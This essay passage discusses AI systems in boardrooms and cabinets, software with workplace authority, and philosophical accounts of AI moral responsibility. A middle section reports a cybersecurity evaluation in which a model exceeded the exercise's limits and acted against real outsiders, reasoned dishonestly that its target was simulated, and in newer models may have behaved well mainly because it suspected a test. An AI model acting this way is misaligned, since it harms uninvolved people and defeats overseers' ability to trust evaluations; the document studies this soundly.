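Some places in an organisation depend on a formal appointment. In Searle's theory of institutions, an appointment gives the appointee a status function, which is a function they can perform only because people collectively recognise them as having a certain status. Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) analyses institutional facts with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of printed paper counts as a twenty-euro note because people accept it as one, and its physical properties alone would not make it usable as money. Searle later argued that declarations create such statuses. Löhr gives the example of a declaration that makes someone president of a chess club.

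A director's position is a status of this kind. A firm's best analyst may understand its business better than anyone on the board and still have no vote. Directors have a full vote even when they are poorly informed. Competence is a good reason to appoint someone, but a person or body with the authority to do so must still make the appointment, and the rules must allow it.

The formula does not require a human body. People give statuses to pieces of paper and to companies, neither of which has one. But a director, unlike a banknote, has duties. On Searle's account, a duty gives its holder a reason to act regardless of what the holder wants. If an AI system could not recognise such reasons, it could hold office only because other people recognised its status, just as a banknote has value only because people recognise it.

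Many company laws keep AI systems off boards by restricting who can be a director. Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Germany's Stock Corporation Act has the same requirement for both the management board and the supervisory board, and Australia and Singapore also allow only individuals. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so a company can hold another seat. In France, a company can sit on the board of a public limited company but must name a human being to represent it. An AI system cannot use these exceptions because it is not a legal person.

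British law also recognises a shadow director, a person whose instructions the appointed directors are accustomed to follow. The definition depends on practice rather than title, but it applies only to a person. Directors who did whatever a program recommended would more likely be breaching their own duty under the same Act to exercise independent judgement.

### Software in the boardroom and the cabinet

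Companies have nevertheless announced AI board members. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, said it had given a board seat to VITAL, a program that analysed data on biotechnology companies. News reports described it as having an equal vote on investments. The program could not legally be a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm's managing partner later described its position as that of an observer. By his account, the partners had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported the investment. This gave the program something like a veto, but the partners kept the authority to make investments and could have ended the agreement whenever they chose.

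In 2024 International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as a board observer to analyse data and comment during meetings. It had no vote, and the human directors still passed the resolutions. In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that its AI system SKAI would be a voting member of its board. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for individuals, so it is doubtful that SKAI's vote counts in law. This doesn't need to be settled while the human members agree by a wide margin, but if SKAI's vote decided a resolution, anyone who objected to the result would have a good reason to challenge it.

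In September 2025 Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a digital assistant on the government's online portal, as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. When asked whether this violated the constitution, President Bajram Begaj did not call the role a ministerial post (CP24, 2025). DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree the president then approved listed sixteen cabinet members, not including Diella, and that its second article made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

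On 18 September a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, was played in parliament. According to Fortune (2025), the speech's argument was that the constitution is about institutions that serve the people, not about chromosomes. This argument fails for the Council of Ministers because Article 100 of the constitution, as DW reports, requires every member to be a natural person. It is a fair point about institutions in general, and Searle could agree with it. Rama's announcement was a declaration that he lacked the authority to make true. The decree did have the necessary authority, but it made Rama responsible.

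There is little sign that Diella has gained influence without the office, as VITAL did. An information technology specialist told DW in October 2025 that Diella was "just a chatbot", and DW found no evidence that it had any real part in decisions. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, though it had said that the system's decisions would be open to audit. Even if Diella could not take a bribe, it would depend on the people who run it, and prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that built it of rigging other tenders. That investigation was still under way.

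### Authority without a title

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through delegation and an organisation's rules, even if the machine does not understand its role. They add that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. In one experiment they review, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate in a repeated game, but lost this advantage once people knew they were playing against a bot. Members of an organisation normally have claims on their colleagues as well as duties to them, and this experiment suggests that people may not readily grant such claims to a machine.

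*From Tool to Agent* looks more closely at how machines acquire authority. It is based on interviews with sixteen workers in the United States: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in a group it calls management, which included two crew members at a chain. All had used a decision-support system for at least three months. The interviewer spent about an hour and a half with each of them at work and had them demonstrate the system. For each system, the study examined who had authority, meaning who issued the important decision, and who had accountability, meaning who had to justify the decision, explain it or bear its consequences.

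The answers fell into three patterns. In healthcare, the AI was an assistant that flagged possible findings or suggested diagnoses, while doctors made the decisions and remained accountable for them. One radiologist wanted the program to warn when the quality of a scan made its reading less reliable. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals they could check against their own judgement, while trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from, but the systems gave everyone the same output.

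In finance the AI was an arbiter, an automated underwriting system that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to tell the customers. One banker said of refused applicants, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan, the other was refused, and the officer could only apologise. Two branch managers recalled customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical event or a natural disaster. The managers thought this should have counted, but the system gave them little opportunity to record it.

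In the third group, the AI was a manager in that following it was the default. A recruiting director said the team usually followed the system's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At the chain, a scheduling system assigned people to stations, and someone visited once a week to check that they were following it. The crew complied for a while after each visit, then went back to arranging things themselves. One crew member wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar, and missed the conversations with managers that the system had replaced. A supply chain analyst, by contrast, said that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

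The study uses the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the mismatch in finance, where the system makes decisions that staff must explain. It uses "accountability" more broadly than Bovens does, because having to explain a decision is enough to count as being accountable.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each pattern is, and the study does not claim that its three roles cover every workplace. Each role also came from a single field, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the profession. Doctors, for example, may keep the final decision because they already have that authority in medicine, whatever software a hospital buys. The study is better evidence that these arrangements exist and that workers notice the difference between them.

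Its test for telling an assistant from a manager is useful well beyond the sample. A system is an assistant if evaluating and overriding its output is a normal part of the job, and a manager if people have to justify departing from it. The baker's bank would probably call its scoring model an assistant, since an officer signs every decision. But the model is a manager by this test, because an officer has to give written grounds for granting a loan below the cut-off and doesn't have to write anything to refuse one.

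A machine needs very few capabilities to have this kind of authority. The study included systems that only apply rules, as long as workers used them directly and their output mattered to decisions. A scheduling program doesn't have to understand what a shift is. It has authority because a company told its staff to follow it and sends someone to check. This is close to a status function, but the company confers it through daily practice, without ceremony. Diella's case involved a great deal of ceremony but had no visible effect on anyone's work.

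### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI and that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give humans orders. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should keep their agency over the future. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to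 undermine human oversight.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an Axios article had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report.

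Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less so for much of what happens inside organisations. A program can assign shifts from start to finish, and those assignments determine who works on Sunday. An underwriting system can refuse a loan in a few seconds, and the refusal is also an exercise of power over the applicant. A company could automate one such task after another without ever deciding to let AI govern anyone.

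People who favour handing more decisions to AI systems often make a comparison with driving. Once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, they say, people should drive much less. Greater competence may be a good reason to give a system authority over some kinds of decision, but it does not show that the system already has that authority, or who should be able to withdraw it. Amodei has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

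### How close do these systems come?

This table compares the examples with the four marks of a full participant. The entries for the board members and Diella are based on what their organisations announced and what reporters found.

| System | Supplies premises | Has recognised authority | Gives and takes reasons | Is bound by commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's refund agent | Yes | As far as the supplier allows | At least in form | No, the supplier is |
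| VITAL | Yes | A veto, while the partners kept to their agreement | It gave analyses | No |
| Aiden Insight | Yes | No vote | At least in form | No |
| SKAI | Yes | A vote of doubtful legal force | At least in form | No |
| Diella | No clear evidence | No, despite the title | Simple answers to users | No, Rama is responsible |
| Underwriting system in the interviews | Yes | Yes | Hardly, and staff had to explain for it | No, the lender is |
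| Scheduling system in the interviews | Yes | Yes, when the crew complied | No | No |

The systems with the most settled authority, which approve loans and assign shifts, are the worst at giving reasons, partly because the people affected by their decisions have little power to demand them. The refund agent can discuss a complaint at length, but it has only as much authority as the supplier gives it. There is no technical obstacle to a bank letting a language-model agent both decide on loans and discuss refusals with applicants. Such an agent would have the first two marks and at least the appearance of the third.

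The fourth mark is harder to supply. If the catering supplier set aside £10,000 for its agent to compensate customers whenever the agent broke a promise, the baker would have a better chance of getting her money. The software could also restrict what the agent may promise as the fund runs down. But the supplier would still own the money and bear the loss. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, similarly argue that when users trust a chatbot less after it has told them something false, this is not bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests of its own. If they are right, the shrinking fund would change what the agent does without giving it anything to lose.

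## Does an AI system have what moral responsibility requires?

Hardly anyone thinks that today's AI systems are morally responsible for what they do (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024, *Find the Gap*), but philosophers disagree about what the systems lack. If they lack a good enough grasp of right and wrong, engineers might be able to supply it, but nobody knows how to give a system feelings. Requiring feelings for moral responsibility may also rule out companies, which people blame for fraud and pollution although a company has no feelings of its own.

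Suppose the baker learns that the bank's AI agent read the earlier lender's admission of error and left it out of the summary. If a human assistant had done this carelessly, she could fairly resent him, but it would be silly to resent a scanner that skipped the page. The agent is like the assistant in some ways that matter for responsibility and like the scanner in others.

### Alternatives for a deterministic program

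In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that an AI system could have free will, which is one important requirement for moral responsibility. He defines free will by three conditions. A system has intentional agency if it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It has alternative possibilities if it could do more than one thing. It has causal control if its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

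List's test for all three is whether they help to explain the system's behaviour. He takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defined an intentional system as anything we can usefully and extensively predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. List, however, treats the success of such explanations only as evidence that a system is an agent. We have good reason to believe in gravity because assuming it exists lets physicists explain a great deal, and he thinks we should believe in agents on the same grounds.

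The test gives different results for the bank's two machines. List considers a chess computer that scores every legal move and plays the best one. A rule that takes each position to the next explains its play just as well as calling it an agent that wants to win, so he does not credit it with free will. The scoring model fails for the same reason, since its formula fully explains why the baker's score was low. For the agent's summary, no one could use an explanation of that kind. A list of the billions of calculations behind it would be accurate but useless, whereas "it took the letter for routine correspondence" might help the bank see what to fix.

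Some critics reply that a language model has no beliefs and only produces text that statistically fits its input. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that an accurate internal picture of the world would help a program predict text, so training may well produce one. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found some evidence of this in 2023. They identified internal states in language models that tracked places and dates consistently, however they worded the prompt.

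Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, set a higher standard. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), they require an agent to maintain its own boundary, derive its norms from what keeps it in existence, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros concluded in 2025 that language models don't meet this standard. Bacteria probably do, so although the standard may be a good account of life, it isn't much help in deciding whom to blame.

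Grothe-Hammer objects that an algorithm could not have selected anything else, which would mean that it fails the condition of alternative possibilities. List answers that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it.

A program whose exact states each have only one successor can still have several possible next states when it is described more coarsely. Suppose a toy program has four internal states, and its rule always leads from state 1 to state 3 and from state 2 to state 4. A coarser description might count states 1 and 2 both as "has read the letter", state 3 as "mentions the letter" and state 4 as "leaves it out". Under that description, a program that has read the letter can either mention it or leave it out. In general, if f(s) is the exact state that follows s, and D(s) is the coarse description of s, then the possible next descriptions after a description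 X are all the values of D(f(s)) for states s with D(s) = X.

List's condition of intentional agency distinguishes having a choice from cases where an outcome only seems open because we don't know the exact state. A coin in the air could land either way if we ignore its exact spin, but it fails the condition because nobody explains how it lands by what it was trying to do. When we do explain behaviour by goals, List argues, we already assume alternatives. For example, a political scientist who explains why someone voted for one party assumes that the voter could have chosen another. A sceptic can insist that only alternatives left open by the exact state count, but people might not have those either.

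According to List, a mental state causally controls an action if the agent would not have acted without that state, and with it would have acted the same way in other, similar circumstances. For example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee controls the raising of his arm because it meets both conditions, even though neurons carry out the movement.

Free will in List's sense does not require consciousness, and List says it is not enough for moral responsibility. Great apes probably have it, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought, and we do not hold them morally responsible.

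### Judging what is right and acting on it

Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) describes what else an agent needs. It is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- The choice is morally significant, because the agent could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- The agent can judge the options, which takes both understanding and access to the evidence.
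- The agent has the control it needs to choose on the basis of that judgement.

The last condition requires more than List's causal control. A dog that steals a sausage controls what it does through its desire for the sausage, which may be enough for free will in List's sense. But the dog cannot make judgements about theft, so no such judgement could have stopped it.

Pettit proposed these conditions to argue that companies can be responsible, and List, who wrote a book on group agency with him, extended the approach to AI. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) treats companies and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent that pursue goals and affect the social world. Pursuing goals is not enough for responsibility, but List tentatively concluded that AI systems might qualify as responsible agents if they can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, have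 the information they need, and control what they do. He saw nothing in electronic hardware that rules this out.

List also concluded that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of moral agency or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. This objection is a reason not to make moral agency a legal requirement, but it doesn't settle whether a system that met Pettit's conditions would be responsible.

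The bank's agent meets the first condition, since the baker's loan depends on what the agent includes in the credit summary. If asked whether a summary should mention a lender's admission of error, it would probably answer well. It is less clear whether that judgement influences the agent when it is working through a file and nobody has asked. The bank has not tested this, but researchers have run a similar test on a different model doing a different kind of task.

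### When a model's answers and its conduct differ

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, was testing how well AI models carry out cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, it took hostile and deceptive action against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended limits and affected real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict such work were off. AISI (2026) reported that the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

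In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the worst case at the institute. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took such a summary from just before a harmful step and introduced up to sixteen changes, each suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue its task from each edited summary, using simulated responses so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it direct questions about the target and the limits of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no changes to sixteen.

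With about four changes, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and fell outside its task. Its behaviour did not change, and even with all sixteen changes it continued in every run. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

This bears on Pettit's second and third conditions. The answers suggest that Mythos 5 could judge the options correctly, at least when asked, but the continuations suggest that this judgement did not control what it did. The replay comes close to directly testing List's first question about causal control, because the researchers changed what the model would say about harm and then checked whether its conduct changed. An explicit prohibition did make a difference, since it usually stopped the model. Mythos 5 might therefore have causal control in List's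 sense, through its goal of finishing the task and its response to instructions, without the control that Pettit requires.

People also act against their own judgement, and we blame them for it. A standard example is a man who knows he shouldn't drive home after four beers and drives anyway. Pettit requires the ability to act on a judgement, and a single failure does not show that someone lacks it. But if the man drove every time, however much evidence we gave him that someone would get hurt, we would start to doubt that his judgement had any effect on what he did.

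The judgement itself may instead have been at fault, if Mythos 5 reached the right conclusion only when asked and never while working. Of the runs where models continued, between 11% and 57%, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. When the researchers asked directly whether the target was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that it was not. For example, it inferred that an AI ran the person's software project because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning".

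The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each attempted the most serious step against an outsider. It compared the reasons found in the models' written reasoning for not going through with it.

| Model | Runs with the most serious step | Main reason given for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
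| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 appears to have held back because it judged that it should. Even this is uncertain, because the newer Anthropic models suspected far more often that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as intended), and they may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

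A replay of one incident cannot show that AI systems in general lack moral control. Both experiments used cybersecurity exercises, and a model that summarises loan files may behave differently. The researchers relied on the models' own written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued although they answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

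The replay does show that good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of good conduct. A bank that asked its agent about fairness and liked the answers would still know little about how the agent would write its next summary.

### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid most of these difficulties in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) because they do not ask what goes on inside a system. As Fourie summarises them, they count something as an agent if it is interactive (it and its environment act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without a direct prompt from outside) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

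Whether something has these properties depends on the level of description. The bank's agent is interactive, and it works through a file on its own once someone starts it. It is less clear whether the agent is adaptable. The trained model stays fixed while the agent works, but what the agent has read in one document affects how it handles the next.

Floridi and Sanders compare such systems to search-and-rescue dogs. The dog may think it is playing a game, but it saves lives, and they see nothing wrong with calling it the source of a good action. They distinguish being the source of an action from being responsible for it, which they think requires mental states. On their view, a system that causes evil deserves no blame, but people can still censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. They call the dog's status "accountability", which is confusing because Bovens uses that word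 for an obligation to explain oneself to others, and the dog has no such obligation.

Their view is closer to List's than it seems. List notes that they deny free will to artificial agents because they think it requires special internal states that only humans, or perhaps superhuman beings, have. Yet they also grant that artificial agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently, which is nearly all that List requires for free will.

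Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate being the source of a harm from deserving blame for it. Companies easily qualify as moral agents in their sense. Their proposal suits an organisation that wants to record that a fault lay in the agent without pretending that the agent is guilty, but it does not help the baker decide whether it makes sense to resent the agent.

### Can something without feelings understand harm?

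In *Moral Zombies* (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Véliz argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent, because no one can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. A zombie could store "do not cause pain" on a list, with a number for its importance, but in her view something that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

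List's view that a zombie could have free will does not answer Véliz, because List agrees that responsibility also requires moral understanding. The dispute is over whether that understanding requires feeling. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain but can still know that it is wrong to burn someone, and we would blame one of them who did it. Véliz could respond that such people have felt fear, grief and humiliation, and can work out from these what pain must be like. The example shows only that understanding why a harm is wrong does not require having felt that particular harm.

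The argument is also more convincing for some wrongs than for others. It is hard to see how anything that had never suffered could fully grasp cruelty. But the bank wronged the baker mainly by judging her on a false record while it held the correction. One can explain why that was unfair without mentioning how it feels, though someone who had never wanted anything might not see why unfairness matters.

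If an agent must itself have feelings to be responsible, companies are not responsible either. Some philosophers accept this. Manuel Velasquez, as Fourie describes his view, holds that only individual people have intentions in the full sense, because only they have conscious minds, and that we treat a company "as if" it had intentions. Anyone who wants to blame companies but not AI systems could reply that a company's members have feelings and can bring their understanding into its decisions. The company's responsibility would then depend on whether they actually do so. If a bank left every judgement about fairness to software, it would be harder to say that the bank understood what it was doing to the baker.

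If current AI systems have no feelings, as Vallor and Vierkant assume, Véliz's objection implies that they cannot be morally responsible. The objection would not apply to a sentient machine, which might exist in the future, although List called conscious AI "very hypothetical" in 2021.

### Does blame need someone it can hurt?

Vallor and Vierkant think the usual debate about knowledge and control is a distraction. Experiments in psychology suggest that biases, hunger and tiredness influence people's choices without their noticing, and that people often make up reasons when asked to explain their choices. Psychologists dispute how reliable some of these findings are. If responsibility required full knowledge and control, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

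Vallor and Vierkant start from what people do when they hold each other responsible. In 1962, P. F. Strawson drew attention to resentment, gratitude and indignation, feelings that people can hardly avoid having towards one another. Later philosophers, including Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, argued that such reactions are justified because they help people become more responsible. Vallor and Vierkant say that responsible agency takes constant practice, like skill at mountain biking and unlike lactose intolerance. When a patient tells a doctor how badly a missed diagnosis has hurt her, the doctor may take more care next time, even if he never finds out why he missed it.

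On this view, blame works because it can hurt the person blamed. The doctor may feel shame and lose his reputation and perhaps his job, while the patient owes him a fair hearing, and both are vulnerable. A machine feels neither shame nor the patient's pain, so blame cannot affect it in this way. This resembles the earlier point that a refund agent with its own compensation fund would still have nothing to lose, but here the loss is meant to improve the agent that bears it.

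One reply is that engineers can improve a machine without hurting it. Dane Leigh Gogoshin argues that reliably behaving in line with moral norms is enough for responsible agency, and developers can train for that. Vallor and Vierkant disagree because they think responsibility practices are meant to develop an agent's own understanding of moral reasons, whereas an engineer who adjusts a machine acts on the engineer's understanding. They borrow Per-Erik Milam's comparison with an asteroid, which people might steer away from Earth without making it a responsible agent.

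The asteroid is a poor comparison for a language model, which can at least take in a complaint and change what it does in response. The comparison fits the replay of Mythos 5 better, because sixteen changes to the evidence of harm had no effect on the model's conduct. A direct order usually did change it, but a responsible agent should respond to evidence of harm without being ordered to.

A stronger reply is that people can deserve blame even when blaming them would do no good. If the credit officer carelessly ignored the letter and then emigrated, she would still be to blame, even though she would never hear the baker's complaint and nothing the baker felt could improve her. People also blame the dead. Vallor and Vierkant explain why the practice of blaming is worth having, and perhaps a community of invulnerable beings would never have developed it. But it does not follow that each person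 who deserves blame must be open to its effects. Their argument gives a good reason not to rely on blaming machines, and a weaker reason to think that no machine could deserve blame.

Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that companies raise much the same problem, since the people a company harms are usually far more vulnerable than it is. A company can lose money and customers, but it does not feel distress. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can still have states that play the same role as guilt and indignation, such as a recognition of wrongdoing that leads it to make amends and change its procedures. If such states are enough for a company, it is not obvious why a suitably built AI system couldn't have them too.

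### Goals that other people chose

An AI system's developers decide what it will aim at. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that this would prevent a robot from being responsible even if it had every capacity that responsibility requires. They use Alfred Mele's theory, in which autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. In Mele's best-known example, a dean wants a philosopher, Beth, to work as hard as her colleague Ann, and has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth then thinks and works just as Ann does. But Ann developed her values herself, while Beth's came from a process that bypassed her ability to examine them, so Beth is not autonomous in the way that Ann is. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that all robots lack this autonomy for the same reason.

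Parents and schools also give children values they did not choose. The usual answer is that a child gradually becomes able to question those values and drop some of them. This suggests that an agent's ability to revise its goals matters more than where they came from. A language model can criticise its instructions if asked, but it normally cannot change its own training.

Beth also differs from a language model in that the brainwashers overrode values she already had. A model has no values before its training, so training takes none away. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that this makes things worse, because the model never had any say. Philosophers disagree about whether a being that someone designed from the start could be responsible, and examples like Beth's do not settle the question.

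Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have favoured models whose reasoning arrives at whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. Their evidence is indirect, since they lacked detailed information about the training. If they are right, the process that gave the model its goal also damaged its ability to notice when it should give the goal up. That would excuse the model more than simply having a goal that someone else chose.

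Companies also begin with goals that other people set for them, so Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, which they adapted from the debate about whether groups can be responsible, applies to companies too. List quotes Hess, who rejects the idea that companies are "effectively puppets" and argues that a company acts for its own reasons once it has its own ways of responding to them. A company can also replace its directors and rewrite its aims, while most AI systems now in use have no comparable ability. On this point companies are better candidates for responsibility than current AI. Designers could narrow the gap by building systems that can review their own goals, though they may have good safety reasons not to.

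### Blameworthy, or only answerable?

The case for blaming current AI systems is weak even without a settled theory of responsibility, so the baker has no good reason to resent the bank's agent. Someone who thinks responsibility requires feelings or vulnerability will say that these systems fail outright. Someone who requires only Pettit's three conditions needs evidence that a system's moral judgements control its conduct, and in the best direct test so far, a prominent model's judgements did not. Newer models have done better, but this may be because their judgements control their conduct better or only because they are better at recognising a test.

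The case against systems that might one day be built is much less secure. Véliz's objection would not apply to a sentient machine, and the installed-goals objection would be much weaker against a machine that could examine and revise its aims. The enactivists' objection would still apply to any machine that did not maintain itself roughly as an organism does. If List is right, a machine needs none of these abilities, and one that reliably acted on sound moral judgements would be a candidate for moral responsibility. Anyone who argues that no machine could ever be morally responsible has to find a requirement that no machine could meet, and then accept what that requirement implies about companies.

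Being answerable requires less than being blameworthy. Vallor and Vierkant give the example of someone who borrows a friend's car, parks it safely, and sees a passing driver scrape it. She has done nothing wrong, but her friend can properly ask her what happened, and she should help with the police report. Following the philosophers Antony Duff and Maximilian Kiener, they also hold that a person can owe an answer even if she has no reasons to give. For example, someone who hits another person without thinking cannot explain why, but still has to respond.

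Daniel Tigard has proposed that designers make AI systems answerable in a limited way, by building them to give explanations and reasons to the people they affect. He accepts that a machine cannot answer for itself as a moral agent. If List's account is right, though, such explanations could sometimes be the system's own reasons, because its beliefs and goals would best explain its conduct. A system could then be answerable, in that it makes sense to ask for its reasons, even though it fails Pettit's test for blame.

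It is hard to know whether to believe the answers. Vallor and Vierkant point out that language models often make things up when asked to explain their mistakes, much as people do, and Mythos 5's arguments about its target all supported the convenient conclusion. If the bank asks its agent why it left out the letter, it should check the reply against the file and the record of what the agent opened. It could also run the same file again with small changes, as the institute did, to see whether the stated reason makes any difference.

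The baker could ask for more than a correct explanation. Duff's list of possible answers includes an apology, a remedy and a reform. The agent can write an apology, but it cannot reopen her application or change how the bank handles letters unless the bank has given it the power to do so. Without that power, she needs someone at the bank to answer with a remedy or a reform.

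## Does using AI leave harms for which nobody is responsible?

If the baker has no good reason to resent the bank's AI agent, she may look for a person to blame and not find one. The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that learning machines would produce cases like hers. People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this becomes unfair once a machine can learn, because neither of them can then predict its behaviour. The argument has five steps:

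1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had suitable control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Learning systems sometimes cause harm through outputs that no human controlled or could have foreseen.
3. The system is not to blame for the harm either.
4. So nobody is to blame for it.
5. Yet somebody should be.

Matthias's argument depends on its last step as well as the others. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) shows that a gap exists only when strong intuitions call for more responsibility than the leading theories can assign to anyone. It gives the example of a storm that destroys a house, where nobody is to blame but there is no gap, because nobody thinks that anyone should be.

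Da Silva also quotes one of Matthias's examples, a program that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images. Its makers took great care to ensure that it would rarely miss a cancer, but much less to avoid false alarms in healthy patients. A patient who gets a false alarm may suffer a good deal of fear and expense because of a pattern that no engineer put into the program.

Matthias thought society had to choose between accepting the gap and giving up such machines, and that giving them up was not realistic. In 2007, however, Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use weapons that select their own targets, because an army fights justly only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths it causes. If such a weapon bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender, he argued, nobody could fairly be held responsible, because its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes,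 the commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

Critics of these arguments mostly respond that some human could have controlled or foreseen the harm, or that the harm doesn't call for blame, and few of them want to blame the machines.

### Blame for taking a risk

The makers of the cancer program could not predict which healthy patients would get a wrong diagnosis, but they had every reason to expect that some would, because they had accepted more of these mistakes in order to miss fewer cancers. Similarly, a brewery that sells bottles it knows may burst is not excused because it cannot predict which customer will be hurt. Matthias's example therefore gives little support to the claim that no human could have foreseen the harm.

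Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that everyday ideas about responsibility can cope with new technology, even if it blurs who is accountable. People already blame one another for taking unreasonable risks. Johannes Himmelreich replies to Sparrow that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does wrongful harm. She decides whether and where to use the weapon, although she does not pick the targets.

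Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, explain how people can be to blame for harm they were not directly involved in. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have left the car at home while he was sober, so he is indirectly to blame for the crash. Someone else can also be indirectly to blame, such as a saboteur who tampered with the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a machine or an organisation does, from enablers, who design, build, manage or regulate it. In one of their examples, a worker is hurt at an industrial plant because the safety officers and managers never put crucial protections in place. The operators have an excuse, but these enablers do not. A self-driving car has no operators, but its engineers may have been negligent.

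At the bank, the credit officer had no control over what the agent left out of its summary. The head of lending had some, because he could have asked somebody to compare a sample of summaries with the full files.

Defenders of the gap can reply that blame for taking a risk often seems much too small for the harm. An engineer who skipped one routine test deserves some blame, but that blame may seem far too little if a passenger has died. Köhler and his colleagues define gaps to include such shortfalls. List has also warned that the responsibility of all the humans involved may not match what we would assign to a person who had done what the machine did.

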